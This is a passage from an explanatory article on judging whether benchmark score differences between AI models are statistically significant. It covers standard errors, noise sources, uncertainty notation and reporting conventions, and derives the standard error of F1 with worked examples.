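# When a difference between two models' benchmark scores is significant: error propagation, uncertainty notation and the one-standard-deviation rule

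## What a benchmark score estimates and why it varies

A benchmark is a standard test for machine learning models, made up of questions with known answers and a rule for turning a model's responses into a score. Developers publish their models' scores on the same benchmarks side by side and usually treat the model with the highest score as the best. But every score comes from a limited number of questions, and a different set of equally suitable questions would have produced a somewhat different score. A small gap between two models' scores may therefore reflect a real difference in ability, or only chance in which questions were included. Statistical methods help a reader judge how large a gap must be before chance is an unlikely explanation.

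AI benchmarking goes back to the late 1980s. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, had spent years funding AI research with ambitious goals and needed to know whether anything had improved. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) recounts how the agency replaced those goals with narrow problems, released data for building models, and measured performance on data that the builders had not seen. Benchmarks of this kind still have the same four parts: a problem, a dataset split into training and test portions, a scoring rule, and a public ranking. In MNIST, a famous early example, a model has to name the handwritten digit in a small image, and its score is the share of test images it names correctly. The best methods now reach about 99.87%.

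### From the tested questions to the untested ones

Most benchmark scores are averages over questions. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0, though some benchmarks give partial credit. A model that solves 82 of 164 problems has an accuracy of 0.50.

The score of 0.50 is exact for those 164 problems, but few people care about those particular problems. Freiesleben and Zezulka compare benchmarks to intelligence tests, where completing a given number sequence matters only as a sign of something more general. Similarly, a model's average over the test questions estimates the average it would reach on an endless supply of questions from the same source. Miller (2024) applies this idea to language models in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a guide from the AI company Anthropic. The guide assumes that the test questions were drawn at random from a very large, unseen population of questions,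 and treats the model's average over that whole population as the quantity of interest.

According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, three conditions are together sufficient to justify this step from sample to population: the test data had no part in building the model, the questions are independent draws from a single source, and there are enough of them. Independence fails easily. DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, has several questions about each passage, so a model that misreads one passage can lose several points, and the questions carry less information than the same number of independent questions would. Miller recalculated the uncertainty of a DROP score with whole passages as the unit and found it was about three times as large.

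Sometimes only the tested questions matter. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of a driving theory test with public questions, where a learner who can answer exactly those questions passes. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *New Report* distinguished "benchmark accuracy", which is performance on the fixed set of questions, from "generalized accuracy", which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is harder to estimate because the choice of questions adds uncertainty. Two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy while the evidence for a difference in generalized accuracy is weak. Claims that one model is better at coding or spotting fraud are nearly always about generalized accuracy.

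### Precision, recall and F1

Accuracy treats all mistakes alike. Many tasks ask a model to find items of one kind (positives) among others (negatives), such as fraudulent transactions among legitimate ones or relevant documents in an archive. Each item falls into one of four groups. A true positive (TP) is a positive item that the model flags, and a false positive (FP) is a negative item that it flags. A false negative (FN) is a positive item that it misses, and a true negative (TN) is a negative item that it does not flag.

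Precision is the share of flagged items that really are positive, TP/(TP+FP). Recall is the share of positive items that the model finds, TP/(TP+FN). A model can buy perfect recall by flagging everything, at the cost of precision, so neither number means much alone. The F1 score combines them in their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Take two fictional models, A and B, and a test of 200 items, 100 of them positive.

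| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 80 | 84 |
| False positives | 20 | 16 |
| False negatives | 20 | 16 |
| True negatives | 80 | 84 |
| Precision | 80/100 = 0.80 | 84/100 = 0.84 |
| Recall | 80/100 = 0.80 | 84/100 = 0.84 |
| F1 | 160/200 = 0.80 | 168/200 = 0.84 |

Hand, Christen and Kirielle (2020) point out in *An Interpretable Transformation of the F-measure* that the harmonic mean lies closer to the smaller of its two inputs. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so a model with precision 1.0 and recall 0.5 gets an F1 of 0.67, where an ordinary average would give 0.75. If either input is zero, F1 is zero.

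True negatives do not appear in the formula at all. If the test contained another 10,000 easy negatives and Model A left every one of them alone, its accuracy would jump from 0.80 to 0.996 and its F1 would stay at 0.80. Hand and colleagues consider this appropriate in fraud detection, where the legitimate transactions are numberless and uninteresting, and less so in medical diagnosis, where correctly clearing a healthy patient matters as well. (For A and B, accuracy and F1 coincide only because each model has as many true negatives as true positives.)

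### Standard deviation, standard error and confidence interval

These three terms describe different things, and confusing them can change the apparent uncertainty several times over.

The standard deviation is the typical distance of individual values from their mean. If a model does very well on some questions and badly on others, its question-level results have a large standard deviation. The standard error is the standard deviation of an estimate, such as the score, across repeated measurements, each with a new set of questions. For an average over n independent questions, the standard error equals the standard deviation of the question-level results divided by √n.

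*Watson & Holmes* (2026), a benchmark that compares human and machine reasoning, has 37 questions. Its question-level scores have a standard deviation of 0.89, so the standard error is 0.89/√37, or about 0.15. Using four times as many questions would halve the standard error but leave the standard deviation roughly unchanged, because adding questions does not make scores vary less from one question to the next.

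For an accuracy, the question-level standard deviation follows from the score itself. A model with accuracy p earns 1 on a share p of the questions, at a distance of 1−p from the mean, and 0 on the rest, at a distance of p. The average squared distance, which statisticians call the variance, is p(1−p)² + (1−p)p², and this simplifies to p(1−p). Hence:

standard error of an accuracy = √(p(1−p)/n)

Wang calculates this for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. If a model solves half of them, its score has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5/164) = 0.039, or about 4 percentage points. With 5,000 questions, the standard error at the same accuracy would be 0.7 percentage points. The formula does not apply directly to F1, which is a ratio of counts, not an average over items.

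The usual 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the score to 1.96 above it, here from about 0.42 to 0.58. If evaluators repeated the measurement many times and built an interval each time, 95% of the intervals would contain the true value, a share statisticians call the coverage. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, warn against two common misreadings. One is that this particular interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value. It either contains the value or does not, and the 95% applies only to the method over many repetitions. The other is that 95% of future scores will land inside this interval. Even under ideal conditions, a second measurement of the same size falls inside the first interval only 83% of the time, because the second score has its own error.

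### Question noise, answer noise and training noise

A score can change between one measurement and the next for three reasons.

- **Question noise** comes from which questions ended up in the test. A student who scores 60% on last year's exam and 50% on this year's may simply have had easier questions last year.
- **Answer noise** comes from a model answering the same question differently on different occasions, since language models usually choose their words partly at random. A darts player who aims at the same spot twice rarely hits it twice.
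- **Training noise** comes from training the model again. Two loaves from one recipe come out slightly different, and so do two models from the same data and the same instructions, because training involves random starting values and a random order of examples.

Question noise is the easiest to overlook because nothing visibly varies. Wang imagines 100 true-or-false questions on which one model gets 50 right and another gets 52. Both give the same answers every time, so there is no answer noise. But if each model has an even chance of knowing the answer to a freshly drawn question, its number of correct answers has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5 across sets of 100 questions, so a lead of two is not unusual.

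Rerunning a model on the same test does not show how much its score depends on the choice of questions. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that interpret images and video, reports repeated runs with different random seeds (numbers that fix a computer's random choices). It warns that the spread of these runs is not a basis for judging whether two models differ, because every run uses the same questions.

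The standard error from a single run includes both question noise and answer noise, because their variances add. In Miller's example, a model's chance of success varies evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. The variance from the choice of question is then 1/12, and the variance from the randomness of the answers averages 1/6. Their sum is 1/4, which equals p(1−p) in the accuracy formula at p = 0.5. Two thirds of this variance is answer noise, and an evaluator could remove most of it by having the model answer each question many times and averaging the results. Reducing the remaining third requires more questions.

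This calculation applies to one finished model, so it leaves out training noise. That noise matters when the claim is about a method, for example that a new training recipe beats an old one. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a project that had been comparing recipes using one trained model each. When the researchers repeated the training with only the seed changed, some of the differences they had been reporting were smaller than the spread between runs of the same recipe.

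### z-scores, p-values, false positives and power

An analyst judges the difference between two models' scores by dividing it by the standard error of that difference, which gives a z-score. A lead of 3 points with a standard error of 2 gives a z-score of 1.5, and the same lead with a standard error of 1 gives a z-score of 3.

The p-value, calculated from the z-score, is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large, in either direction, if the two models were equally good. A z-score of 1.5 gives a p-value of 0.13 and a z-score of 3 gives 0.003, so the same 3-point lead can be unremarkable in one test and hard to explain by chance in another. By convention, researchers call a difference statistically significant when the p-value is 0.05 or less, which corresponds to a z-score of at least 1.96.

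A p-value is calculated by assuming that the two models are equally good, so a p-value of 0.05 does not mean there is a 5% chance that they are. Greenland and colleagues stress that the calculation also assumes everything else in the statistical model, which beginners' definitions tend to omit. A tiny p-value may therefore come from a real difference in ability, from test questions that leaked into one model's training data, or from a researcher who ran ten comparisons and published the most striking one.

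A rule for declaring a winner can produce a false positive, where it picks a winner between two equally good models, or it can miss a real difference. The false positive rate is how often the rule picks a winner when the models are equally good, which is 5% under the 0.05 convention if the assumptions hold. Power is how often the rule detects a real difference of a given size. A less strict threshold raises both, so it detects more real improvements but also produces more false positives. Adding questions raises power without raising the false positive rate.

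Low power also makes compatible results look contradictory. Greenland and colleagues consider two studies of the same real effect, each with 80% power, a common design target. Both studies detect the effect only 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8), and only one detects it 32% of the time. A significant result on one benchmark and a non-significant result on a similar one may therefore be consistent.

Model B has an F1 of 0.84 and Model A an F1 of 0.80. B classified 168 of the 200 items correctly and A classified 160. Does that eight-item lead show that B is the better model?

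## How uncertainty is written in papers, and how readers take it

Whether an eight-item lead is convincing depends on how uncertain the two scores are. Model A has an F1 of 0.800 with a standard error of 0.031, and Model B has an F1 of 0.840 with a standard error of 0.028. Both standard errors come from error propagation, which calculates the uncertainty of a derived quantity from the uncertainties of its inputs. A published table gives each score and its uncertainty in a short notation. Readers need to know which quantity the notation stands for, but often they can't tell.

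### Four ways to write one standard error

| Notation | Model A |
|---|---|
| Plus-minus | 0.800 ± 0.031 |
| Digits in parentheses | 0.800(31) |
| Standard error under the score | 0.800 with (0.031) on the line below |
| Error bar | a line on a chart from 0.769 to 0.831 |

In 0.800(31), the digits in parentheses give the uncertainty in the last digits of the score, so 31 means 0.031. *Standard Uncertainty and Relative Standard Uncertainty*, a reference page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives the example 1234.56789(11), which means 1234.56789 ± 0.00011. The notation saves space, but dropping a zero from the score changes the uncertainty. Writing 0.80(31) instead of 0.800(31) reports an uncertainty of 0.31, which is ten times too large.

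For language models, Miller recommends writing the standard error in full beneath the score and putting the number of questions in a separate column. One of Miller's fictional models scores 83.6% on HumanEval, with (3.2%) underneath and 164 in the questions column. Readers can see from the table that the score is uncertain because the benchmark has few questions.

An error bar is a line drawn through a score on a chart. Model A's would run from 0.769 to 0.831 if it extended one standard error each way, and from 0.739 to 0.861 if it showed a 95% confidence interval. Readers can't tell from the bar alone which one it shows, so the caption has to specify it.

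### What the measurement guides recommend

Measurement science has had written conventions for reporting uncertainty since the 1980s. The main reference is the *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (GUM), published by a joint committee of international standards bodies (JCGM, 2008). It grew out of a 1980 working group that wanted laboratories to express uncertainties as standard deviations and to state any factor they multiplied them by. In 1986 the international committee for weights and measures went further and asked all participants in its international comparisons to report uncertainty "in terms of one standard deviation".

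The GUM's basic quantity is the standard uncertainty, the estimated standard deviation of a result. For a benchmark score, this is the standard error. (The guide's glossary lists "standard error of the mean" as an incorrect name for the standard deviation of a mean, but statisticians use it widely.) When users need a range that very probably includes the true value, the laboratory multiplies the standard uncertainty by a coverage factor k and reports the product as the expanded uncertainty. With k = 2, Model A's expanded uncertainty is 0.062, so its range is 0.738 to 0.862.

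How much a given k covers depends on how the errors are distributed. NIST's *Expanded Uncertainty* lists the shares for a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve:

| k | Share of the distribution covered |
|---|---|
| 1 | 68.27% |
| 1.645 | 90% |
| 2 | 95.45% |
| 2.576 | 99% |
| 3 | 99.73% |

NIST uses a coverage factor of k = 2 by convention. A laboratory needs a larger factor when it has estimated the standard deviation from only a few readings, because that estimate is imprecise. In one of JCGM's examples, with the equivalent of ten readings, 95% coverage requires k = 2.26.

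JCGM advises laboratories to avoid ± for a standard uncertainty whenever possible, because scientists have traditionally used the sign for intervals with a high level of confidence. A reader who sees 0.800 ± 0.031 may therefore assume that the true value almost certainly lies between 0.769 and 0.831. An explanatory sentence helps, but JCGM points out that writers can accidentally leave it out. Scientists have not traditionally used parentheses, as in 0.800(31), for high-confidence intervals.

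The number after a ± sign can mean different things, even on NIST's own pages. On the page on constants, it is one standard uncertainty. In a worked example for a 100-gram weight in NIST's *Reporting Uncertainty*, (100.02147 ± 0.00070) g, it is two standard uncertainties. NIST explains the notation on both pages, and its policy is to report either the expanded uncertainty together with the coverage factor k or the standard uncertainty. Without the explanation, a reader could misjudge the standard uncertainty by a factor of two.

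JCGM also advises giving an uncertainty to at most two significant digits and rounding the result to match. A resistance of 10.05762 ohms with an uncertainty of 0.027 ohms is rounded to 10.058 ohms. Model A's unrounded standard error is 0.03098, so 0.800 ± 0.031 follows the advice.

One digit is often too few for an uncertainty. Both models would then have an uncertainty of 0.03, which could have been rounded from anything between 0.025 and 0.035. The larger value is 40% above the smaller, and the same error carries through to any z-score that a reader calculates from it. A score can also have too many digits. On a 200-item test, one item changes the accuracy by half a percentage point, so the second decimal in an accuracy of 84.27% adds no useful information.

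### What "±" can stand for

Cumming, Fidler and Vaux, in *Error bars in experimental biology*, distinguish two kinds of error bar. Descriptive bars, such as standard deviations, show how spread out the data are, while inferential bars, such as standard errors and confidence intervals, help a reader compare groups. *Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty* (2020) explains that a bar of 1.96 standard errors each way shows where the mean plausibly lies, and a bar of 1.96 standard deviations each way shows where individual outcomes fall. Researchers also commonly draw bars of one standard error.

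In machine learning, the standard deviation after a ± usually describes repeated runs. Suppose a paper prints 0.800 ± 0.031 for Model A and 0.840 ± 0.028 for Model B and explains nothing. The 95% confidence intervals depend heavily on what the author had in mind:

| If the number after ± is | Model A, 95% interval | Model B, 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| a standard error | 0.739 to 0.861 | 0.785 to 0.895 |
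| half of a 95% interval | 0.769 to 0.831 | 0.812 to 0.868 |
| a standard deviation across ten training runs | 0.778 to 0.822 | 0.820 to 0.860 |

(For the training runs, the scores are averages over ten runs, so the standard error is the printed number divided by √10, and the factor is JCGM's 2.26.)

If the printed numbers are standard errors, each model's score is well inside the other's interval, and a reader would hesitate to call B better. If they are half-widths of 95% intervals, neither score is inside the other's interval. If they are standard deviations across training runs, the intervals barely meet. The same printed number gives model A an interval nearly three times as wide when it is read as a standard error as when it is read as a standard deviation across runs.

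The training-run interval also leaves out question noise, because all ten runs used the same 200 questions.

Software defaults can also determine which interval a paper reports. Wolfram Research's *ComputeUncertainty* (2019) documents an option that adds uncertainties to the accuracy and F1 of a classifier, a model that sorts items into categories. According to the documentation, the interval "typically corresponds to one standard deviation". For a score from one test set, that means one standard error, so a user who copies the output into a paper publishes a range with roughly 68% coverage. A reader who assumes 95% coverage will think the score is about twice as precise as it is.

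### The NeurIPS checklist

NeurIPS (2021), one of the largest machine-learning conferences, introduced a checklist that asks authors about the uncertainty in their results. Some of its wording comes from an earlier checklist on reproducibility. The NeurIPS checklist is now compulsory, and the organisers reject papers that omit it without sending them to reviewers.

The 2023 item on statistical significance, which Recht (2025) quotes in *standard error of what now*, asked whether authors had reported error bars, "e.g., with respect to the random seed", or other information about significance. The seed example pointed authors towards training noise. In 2024 the organisers added a list of requirements, which Recht calls "statistics creep" and attributes to lobbying by some unknown person. The longer version lets authors choose the source of variation but requires them to name it.

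Under the current NeurIPS guidelines, authors should explain how they calculated their error bars, what they assumed, and whether the bars show the standard deviation or the standard error of the mean. The guidelines also cover width: "It is OK to report 1-sigma error bars, but one should state it." Sigma is the usual symbol for a standard deviation, but a one-sigma bar can extend either one standard deviation or one standard error each way, so authors need to state both the width and which of the two they used.

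NeurIPS advises authors to write "2-sigma error bar" rather than "96% CI" if they have not checked that their errors are normally distributed. This makes sense because a 2-sigma bar can be calculated for any distribution, but it may not give 96% coverage if the errors aren't normal. NeurIPS also warns against symmetric error bars that include impossible values. For instance, an F1 of 0.98 ± 0.03 would extend to 1.01, although F1 cannot exceed 1.

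Papers vary in how well they explain their error bars. *Local-Order Auxiliary Losses Can Improve Autoencoder Reconstruction* (2025) clearly identifies its ± as the sample standard deviation over training repetitions, and its captions give the source of the variation. *Least squares variational inference* (2025) reports "one standard-deviation confidence intervals" over 100 independent repetitions. That phrase leaves unclear whether the bars show the standard deviation of the 100 results or the standard error of their mean, which is a tenth as large.

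*FACE* (2025) states in its justification that the error bars are "clearly labeled using the '±' notation", but does not explain there what the symbol means. *An Agentic Approach with Evidence-Grounded Verification for Multimodal Emotion Reasoning in Conversation* (2026) answers "No" and gives F-scores, precision and recall from a single run on 480 test samples, without error bars. NeurIPS does not generally treat "No" as grounds for rejection. The answer is candid, but the omission matters with so few samples, because an accuracy of 0.80 on a test of that size has a standard error of 1.8 percentage points.

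### How often papers and laboratories report uncertainty

The largest count comes from *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), which started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences, three in machine learning (2018 to 2024) and three in language processing (2020 to 2024). A keyword search for language model benchmarks left 2,189. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, screened these down to 522, and 29 expert reviewers read those 522 and kept 445. Each article they kept introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one, and reported how language models performed on it.

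Only 16.0% of the articles, about 71, used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The share that ran a test may be smaller, because the 16.0% includes articles that only reported an uncertainty. People often cite the figure as the share that ran statistical tests, as Bean and colleagues do themselves in their recommendations.

If the 445 articles were a random sample of benchmark papers, the standard error on the 16% would be 1.7 points, which is small compared with the gap between 16% and any share that could be called normal practice. Coding errors are a bigger concern. One primary reviewer coded each article, and when reviewers coded 46 articles twice, their agreement averaged 0.52 across 30 questions, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Even so, the errors would have to run very strongly in one direction for the true share to be a majority. The review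 also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without formal peer review.

Bean and colleagues give a score in their own review without uncertainty, a habit they criticise. They report an F1 of 84% for the GPT-4o mini screening, which they checked against human labels on 50 articles. Model B has the same F1 on 200 items. On 50 items with the same mix of errors, its standard error would double to about 0.056.

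An article can also be included in this count without addressing question noise. Bean and colleagues use GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, as a worked example, and under statistical methods they credit it for comparisons over multiple runs with standard deviations. Those runs all use the same questions, so the standard deviations don't capture question noise. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, cautions that the 16% figure does not mean every reported difference is noise. A large lead on thousands of questions can be real even if the paper reports no error bars.

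Counting how often developers report uncertainty in their own announcements is harder. In 2024 Miller found error bars "noticeably absent" from question-and-answer benchmarks. Two exceptions, Chatbot Arena (a ranking based on users' votes) and the technical report on Meta's Llama 3 models, used confidence intervals.

By 2026 more charts had error bars, according to Arawjo (2026), in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*. Arawjo, who studies human-computer interaction at the Université de Montréal, describes what several organisations print:

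| Organisation | What Arawjo found |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | accuracy ± standard error, for a mathematics system |
| Anthropic | bars "computed by bootstrap sampling within problems", quantity not named |
| Scale AI | an unlabelled ±, called a "range" on the full leaderboard |
| Epoch AI | standard errors, labelled in only two views of an interactive chart |
| METR | 95% confidence intervals, clearly labelled but very faint |

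Bootstrap sampling means recalculating a score on many random resamples of the data to see how much it varies. Anthropic doesn't specify in its caption whether the bars show a standard error or an interval, or what level an interval would have. The phrase "within problems" may mean that Anthropic resampled the attempts at each problem and kept the problems fixed. If so, the bars include the randomness in the model's answers but not the randomness in which problems were chosen.

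Arawjo gathered these examples informally, mostly from charts that circulated on social media over about a month. They show that some prominent organisations publish unlabelled bars, but not how common each practice is. The list doesn't include OpenAI. Miller mentions that OpenAI's evaluation software calculates standard errors by bootstrapping, but that doesn't establish what the company reports in its announcements.

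### How readers interpret the bars

Belia and colleagues (2005), in *Researchers misunderstand confidence intervals and standard error bars*, invited researchers who had published journal articles in psychology, behavioural neuroscience and medicine to a website that showed two means with error bars. The 473 respondents had to adjust the figure until the two means were just significantly different at the 0.05 level.

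Belia and colleagues found that many researchers had "severe misconceptions" about how error bars relate to significance and did not adequately distinguish standard error bars from confidence intervals. The distinction matters because, when two bars of equal length just touch, the p-value for independent means is about 0.16 if they are standard errors and 0.006 if they are 95% intervals.

The respondents also tended to miss that it matters whether the two means came from separate groups or from repeated measurements of the same people. Benchmark comparisons usually resemble repeated measurements, because both models answer the same questions. Error bars on the separate scores don't show how often the two models get the same questions right.

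The respondents were volunteers from other fields, and the study is two decades old, so its results may not carry over exactly to readers of machine-learning papers. But I would be surprised if those readers did much better, since the respondents had all published research.

In *Error Bars Considered Harmful*, Correll and Gleicher (2013) ran crowd-sourced experiments to test whether people became less confident about a mean when its error bar grew longer. Some viewers got even this basic inference wrong. Their full paper of the same title (2014) compared the standard bar chart with other designs, including a modified box plot, with a box for the 50% interval and whiskers for the 95% interval, and a gradient plot, a block of colour that is solid across the 95% interval and fades out beyond it.

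Arawjo's summary of the 2014 paper describes two problems with error bars on bar charts. First, viewers judge values inside the coloured bar to be likelier than values outside it. Model A's bar would rise from 0 to 0.80, so a true F1 of 0.78 would look more plausible than one of 0.82, although both are equally far from the score. Second, viewers treat every value within the error bar as possible and every value beyond it as ruled out. Gradient plots led to more accurate judgements, probably in part because they have no hard edge to misread.

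### Standard errors or 95% intervals

Arawjo wants developers to draw 95% confidence intervals by default and to label them. A one-standard-error bar contains the true value only about 68% of the time, yet readers who see a gap between two such bars tend to treat the difference as certain. Suppose Model B had scored 0.87, with a standard error of 0.025. Its one-standard-error bar would start at 0.845, above the end of Model A's at 0.831, but the 95% bars would overlap from 0.821 to 0.861. If the two models had taken separate tests, the p-value would be about 0.08, so the gap between the shorter bars would make the difference look more certain than it is.

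A reader can compute a confidence interval from a score and its labelled standard error. In Miller's layout, the standard error is in parentheses, and the reader multiplies it by 1.96 to get the half-width of a 95% interval, or by 2.576 for a 99% interval. JCGM likewise says that multiplying by a constant to get an expanded uncertainty "provides no new information". A reader can also recover the standard error by dividing the full width of a 95% interval by 3.92. Model A's interval is 0.122 wide, which gives a standard error of 0.031.

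The argument for reporting standard errors seems right for tables, because readers often want to calculate something and need that number. It is weaker for charts, which people judge by eye. Researchers who confuse standard-error bars with confidence intervals are unlikely to double a standard-error bar in their heads to approximate a 95% interval.

The reply also assumes that a multiple of the standard error gives a good interval, which may not be true on small tests. A model that answers all 20 questions correctly has an accuracy of 1.00 and, by the usual formula, a standard error of √(1 × 0/20) = 0. Any multiple of this gives an interval of zero width, but 20 correct answers don't show that the model can never fail. Arawjo argues that developers can choose an interval method that suits small or skewed samples and check its coverage by simulation. Readers can't do this with only the standard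 error, but they can, at least for accuracy, if they also have the number of questions. This is a good reason to report that number, as Miller suggests.

Longer bars can also mislead, because two 95% intervals can overlap slightly even when the difference is significant. Viewers who look for a gap between the bars will miss real differences. Arawjo accepts this and considers some extra caution warranted, since benchmarks imperfectly measure the abilities they are supposed to test. This defence is less convincing, because a flawed benchmark may favour one model by any amount, and a longer bar does not correct for that. JCGM warns against a similar practice in laboratories, enlarging an uncertainty to make up for a known error instead of correcting it.

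Arawjo also proposes a version of the gradient plot for AI results. It is solid across the 95% interval, then fades to 20% opacity at the edge of the 99% interval and 2% at the edge of the 99.9% interval. Correll and Gleicher's findings give some reason to expect it would help, though they tested a different fade.

Cumming and Finch (2005), in *Inference by Eye*, recommend looking for bars that relate directly to the effect of interest, which avoids much of the dispute. For Models A and B, that effect is the lead of 0.04. A chart could show the lead as a single point with its own 95% interval, and the reader would only have to check whether the interval includes zero.

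## Calculating the uncertainty of an F1 score

An interval for Model B's lead over Model A requires the uncertainty of each model's F1. Accuracy is an average of ones and zeros, so its standard error is √(p(1−p)/n). Because F1 is a ratio with true positives in both the numerator and the denominator, analysts instead calculate its uncertainty from that of the counts, using Gaussian error propagation, which statisticians call the delta method.

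### How error propagation works

Suppose a carpenter measures the side of a square board as 10 cm, with a standard error of 0.1 cm. Around that length, the area grows by about 20 cm² for each extra centimetre of side, so the area of 100 cm² has a standard error of about 20 × 0.1 = 2 cm². Squares with sides of 9.9 and 10.1 cm have areas of 98.01 and 102.01 cm², each within 0.01 cm² of the estimated 98 and 102 cm².

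The 20 is the derivative of the area at 10 cm, which is the slope of the tangent at that point. Error propagation replaces a function with its tangent at the measured value. Because the tangent is a straight line, an error in the input is multiplied by its slope, and so is the standard error.

For a quantity f that depends on two inputs, x and y, the formula is:

variance of f ≈ (∂f/∂x)² × variance of x + (∂f/∂y)² × variance of y + 2 × (∂f/∂x) × (∂f/∂y) × covariance of x and y

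The partial derivative ∂f/∂x is the rate at which f changes with x when y is held fixed. Each further input adds a squared term, and each further pair of inputs adds a covariance term. The standard error of f is the square root of the total. Measurement scientists call this formula the law of propagation of uncertainty (JCGM, 2023).

The covariance term can make a large difference to the uncertainty. Suppose the carpenter measures the length and width of a board separately and gets 10 cm for both, each with a standard error of 0.1 cm. If the two errors are independent, the area has a standard error of √(1² + 1²) = 1.4 cm². If both errors come from the same stretched tape measure, they are equal, and the standard error is 2 cm². Leaving out the covariance would then understate the uncertainty by about 30%.

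The approximation requires small errors or a nearly straight function, so that the tangent stays close to the curve over the range of the errors. If the side of the square were 10 ± 5 cm, the tangent would give areas from 0 to 200 cm², but the true areas are from 25 to 225 cm². When a function is significantly non-linear, a draft amendment to the GUM, JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2025), requires laboratories to add higher-order terms, which account for the bend in the curve. The analyst must also know the covariances or have a good reason to set them to zero.

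Gaussian error propagation does not require Gaussian (normal) errors, because its formula uses only variances and covariances, which exist for many kinds of error distribution. Normality matters later, when the analyst turns the standard error into a 95% interval or a p-value. The central limit theorem usually justifies this step for scores from a large test, because the sum of many small independent contributions is approximately normal.

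*Beyond Point Estimates* (Hong, Lim and Bae, 2026) shows that the method works for any score that is a smooth function of the shares of true and false positives and negatives, including accuracy, recall and F1. The result does not cover extreme cases such as a precision of exactly 0% or 100%.

### From four counts to one standard error

Model A's results on 200 test items are 80 true positives, 20 false positives, 20 false negatives and 80 true negatives. Another 200 items from the same source would give slightly different counts. If the items are independent, the four counts follow a multinomial distribution, which extends the distribution of heads and tails in coin tosses to more than two outcomes. *Position* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) derives the variance of F1 from this distribution by error propagation.

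The derivation needs the variances and covariances of the counts. For groups with shares p and q of n items:

variance of one count = np(1−p)

covariance of two counts = −npq

The covariance is negative because an item in one group cannot also be in another. Model A's true positive count has a variance of 200 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 48, and its covariance with the false positive count is −200 × 0.4 × 0.1 = −8.

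The calculation also needs the partial derivatives, which show how much F1 changes when a count goes up by one. D is the denominator of F1, 2TP + FP + FN, which is 200 for Model A.

| One more | Changes F1 by | For Model A |
|---|---|---|
| True positive | 2(1−F1)/D | +0.002 |
| False positive | −F1/D | −0.004 |
| False negative | −F1/D | −0.004 |
| True negative | 0 | 0 |

Recalculating F1 directly gives almost the same values. With one more true positive, Model A's F1 is 162/202 = 0.802, and with one more false positive it is 160/201 = 0.796.

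Putting the variances and covariances into the propagation formula gives:

variance of F1 ≈ sum of (change² × count) − (sum of (change × count))²/n

The second part is zero. For Model A, the true positives contribute 80 × 0.002 = 0.16 to the sum inside the brackets and the 40 mistakes contribute −40 × 0.004 = −0.16. They cancel for every model, because F1 depends only on the proportions of the counts, and multiplying all of them by the same factor leaves it unchanged. What remains is:

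variance of F1 ≈ TP × (2(1−F1)/D)² + (FP + FN) × (F1/D)²

From the definition of F1, TP equals F1 × D/2, and FP + FN equals (1−F1) × D. Substituting both gives F1(1−F1) × (2(1−F1) + F1)/D, and therefore:

**variance of F1 ≈ F1(1−F1)(2−F1) / (2TP + FP + FN)**

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| F1(1−F1)(2−F1) | 0.1920 | 0.1559 |
| 2TP + FP + FN | 200 | 200 |
| Variance | 0.00096 | 0.00078 |
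| Standard error | 0.031 | 0.028 |

The formula does not include the number of true negatives or the total number of items. Adding 10,000 negatives that Model A classifies correctly would cut the standard error of its accuracy to 0.0006 but leave the standard error of its F1 at 0.031. A large test set can therefore still give a very uncertain F1 if positives are rare.

### The same result from a single proportion

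Lam, Gopal and Qian (2023), in *Confidence Intervals for the F1 Score*, reach the same standard error with only one derivative. They set the true negatives aside and count the remaining items, ν = TP + FP + FN. These are the items that are positive, that the model flagged, or both. The share of true positives among them, TP/ν, is a plain proportion, which Hand and colleagues named F*. F1 follows from it:

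F1 = 2F*/(1 + F*)

Model A has ν = 120 and F* = 80/120 = 0.667. The accuracy formula applies to this proportion and gives a standard error of √(0.667 × 0.333/120) = 0.043. The slope of F1 at that point is 2/(1 + F*)² = 0.72, so the standard error of F1 is 0.72 × 0.043 = 0.031, as before. In general terms, the variance is:

F1(1−F1)(2−F1)² / (2ν)

This formula is equivalent to that of Bowyer and colleagues because 2ν = (2−F1) × D. For Model A, both sides of this equation are 240.

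Because F* is the only input, the tangent approximation is easy to check. If F* rises by one standard error, Model A's F1 rises by 0.0302, and if F* falls by the same amount, F1 falls by 0.0318. The tangent gives 0.0310 in both directions. On a test with only 20 items and the same mix of results, the actual changes would be +0.091 and −0.107, against the tangent's ±0.098. The approximation is less accurate on small tests, where simulations also show that the resulting intervals contain the true F1 too rarely.

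Lam and colleagues also give an example with real data, in which they trained BERT, a language model from Google, to find suggestions for improvement in software forum posts. On 833 test posts, 87 of them suggestions, the model produced 77 true positives, 44 false positives and 10 false negatives. The F1 is 154/208 = 0.740. Its variance is 0.740 × 0.260 × 1.260/208 = 0.00116, so the standard error is 0.034 and the 95% interval is 0.674 to 0.807, as the paper reports. Putting this F1 into the accuracy formula with n = 833 would give a standard error of 0.015, less than half the correct value, because n would include the 702 true negatives, which are not part of the F1 calculation.

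### Precision and recall are not independent

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so an analyst can calculate its uncertainty from their standard errors, but only if the calculation includes the covariance between precision and recall.

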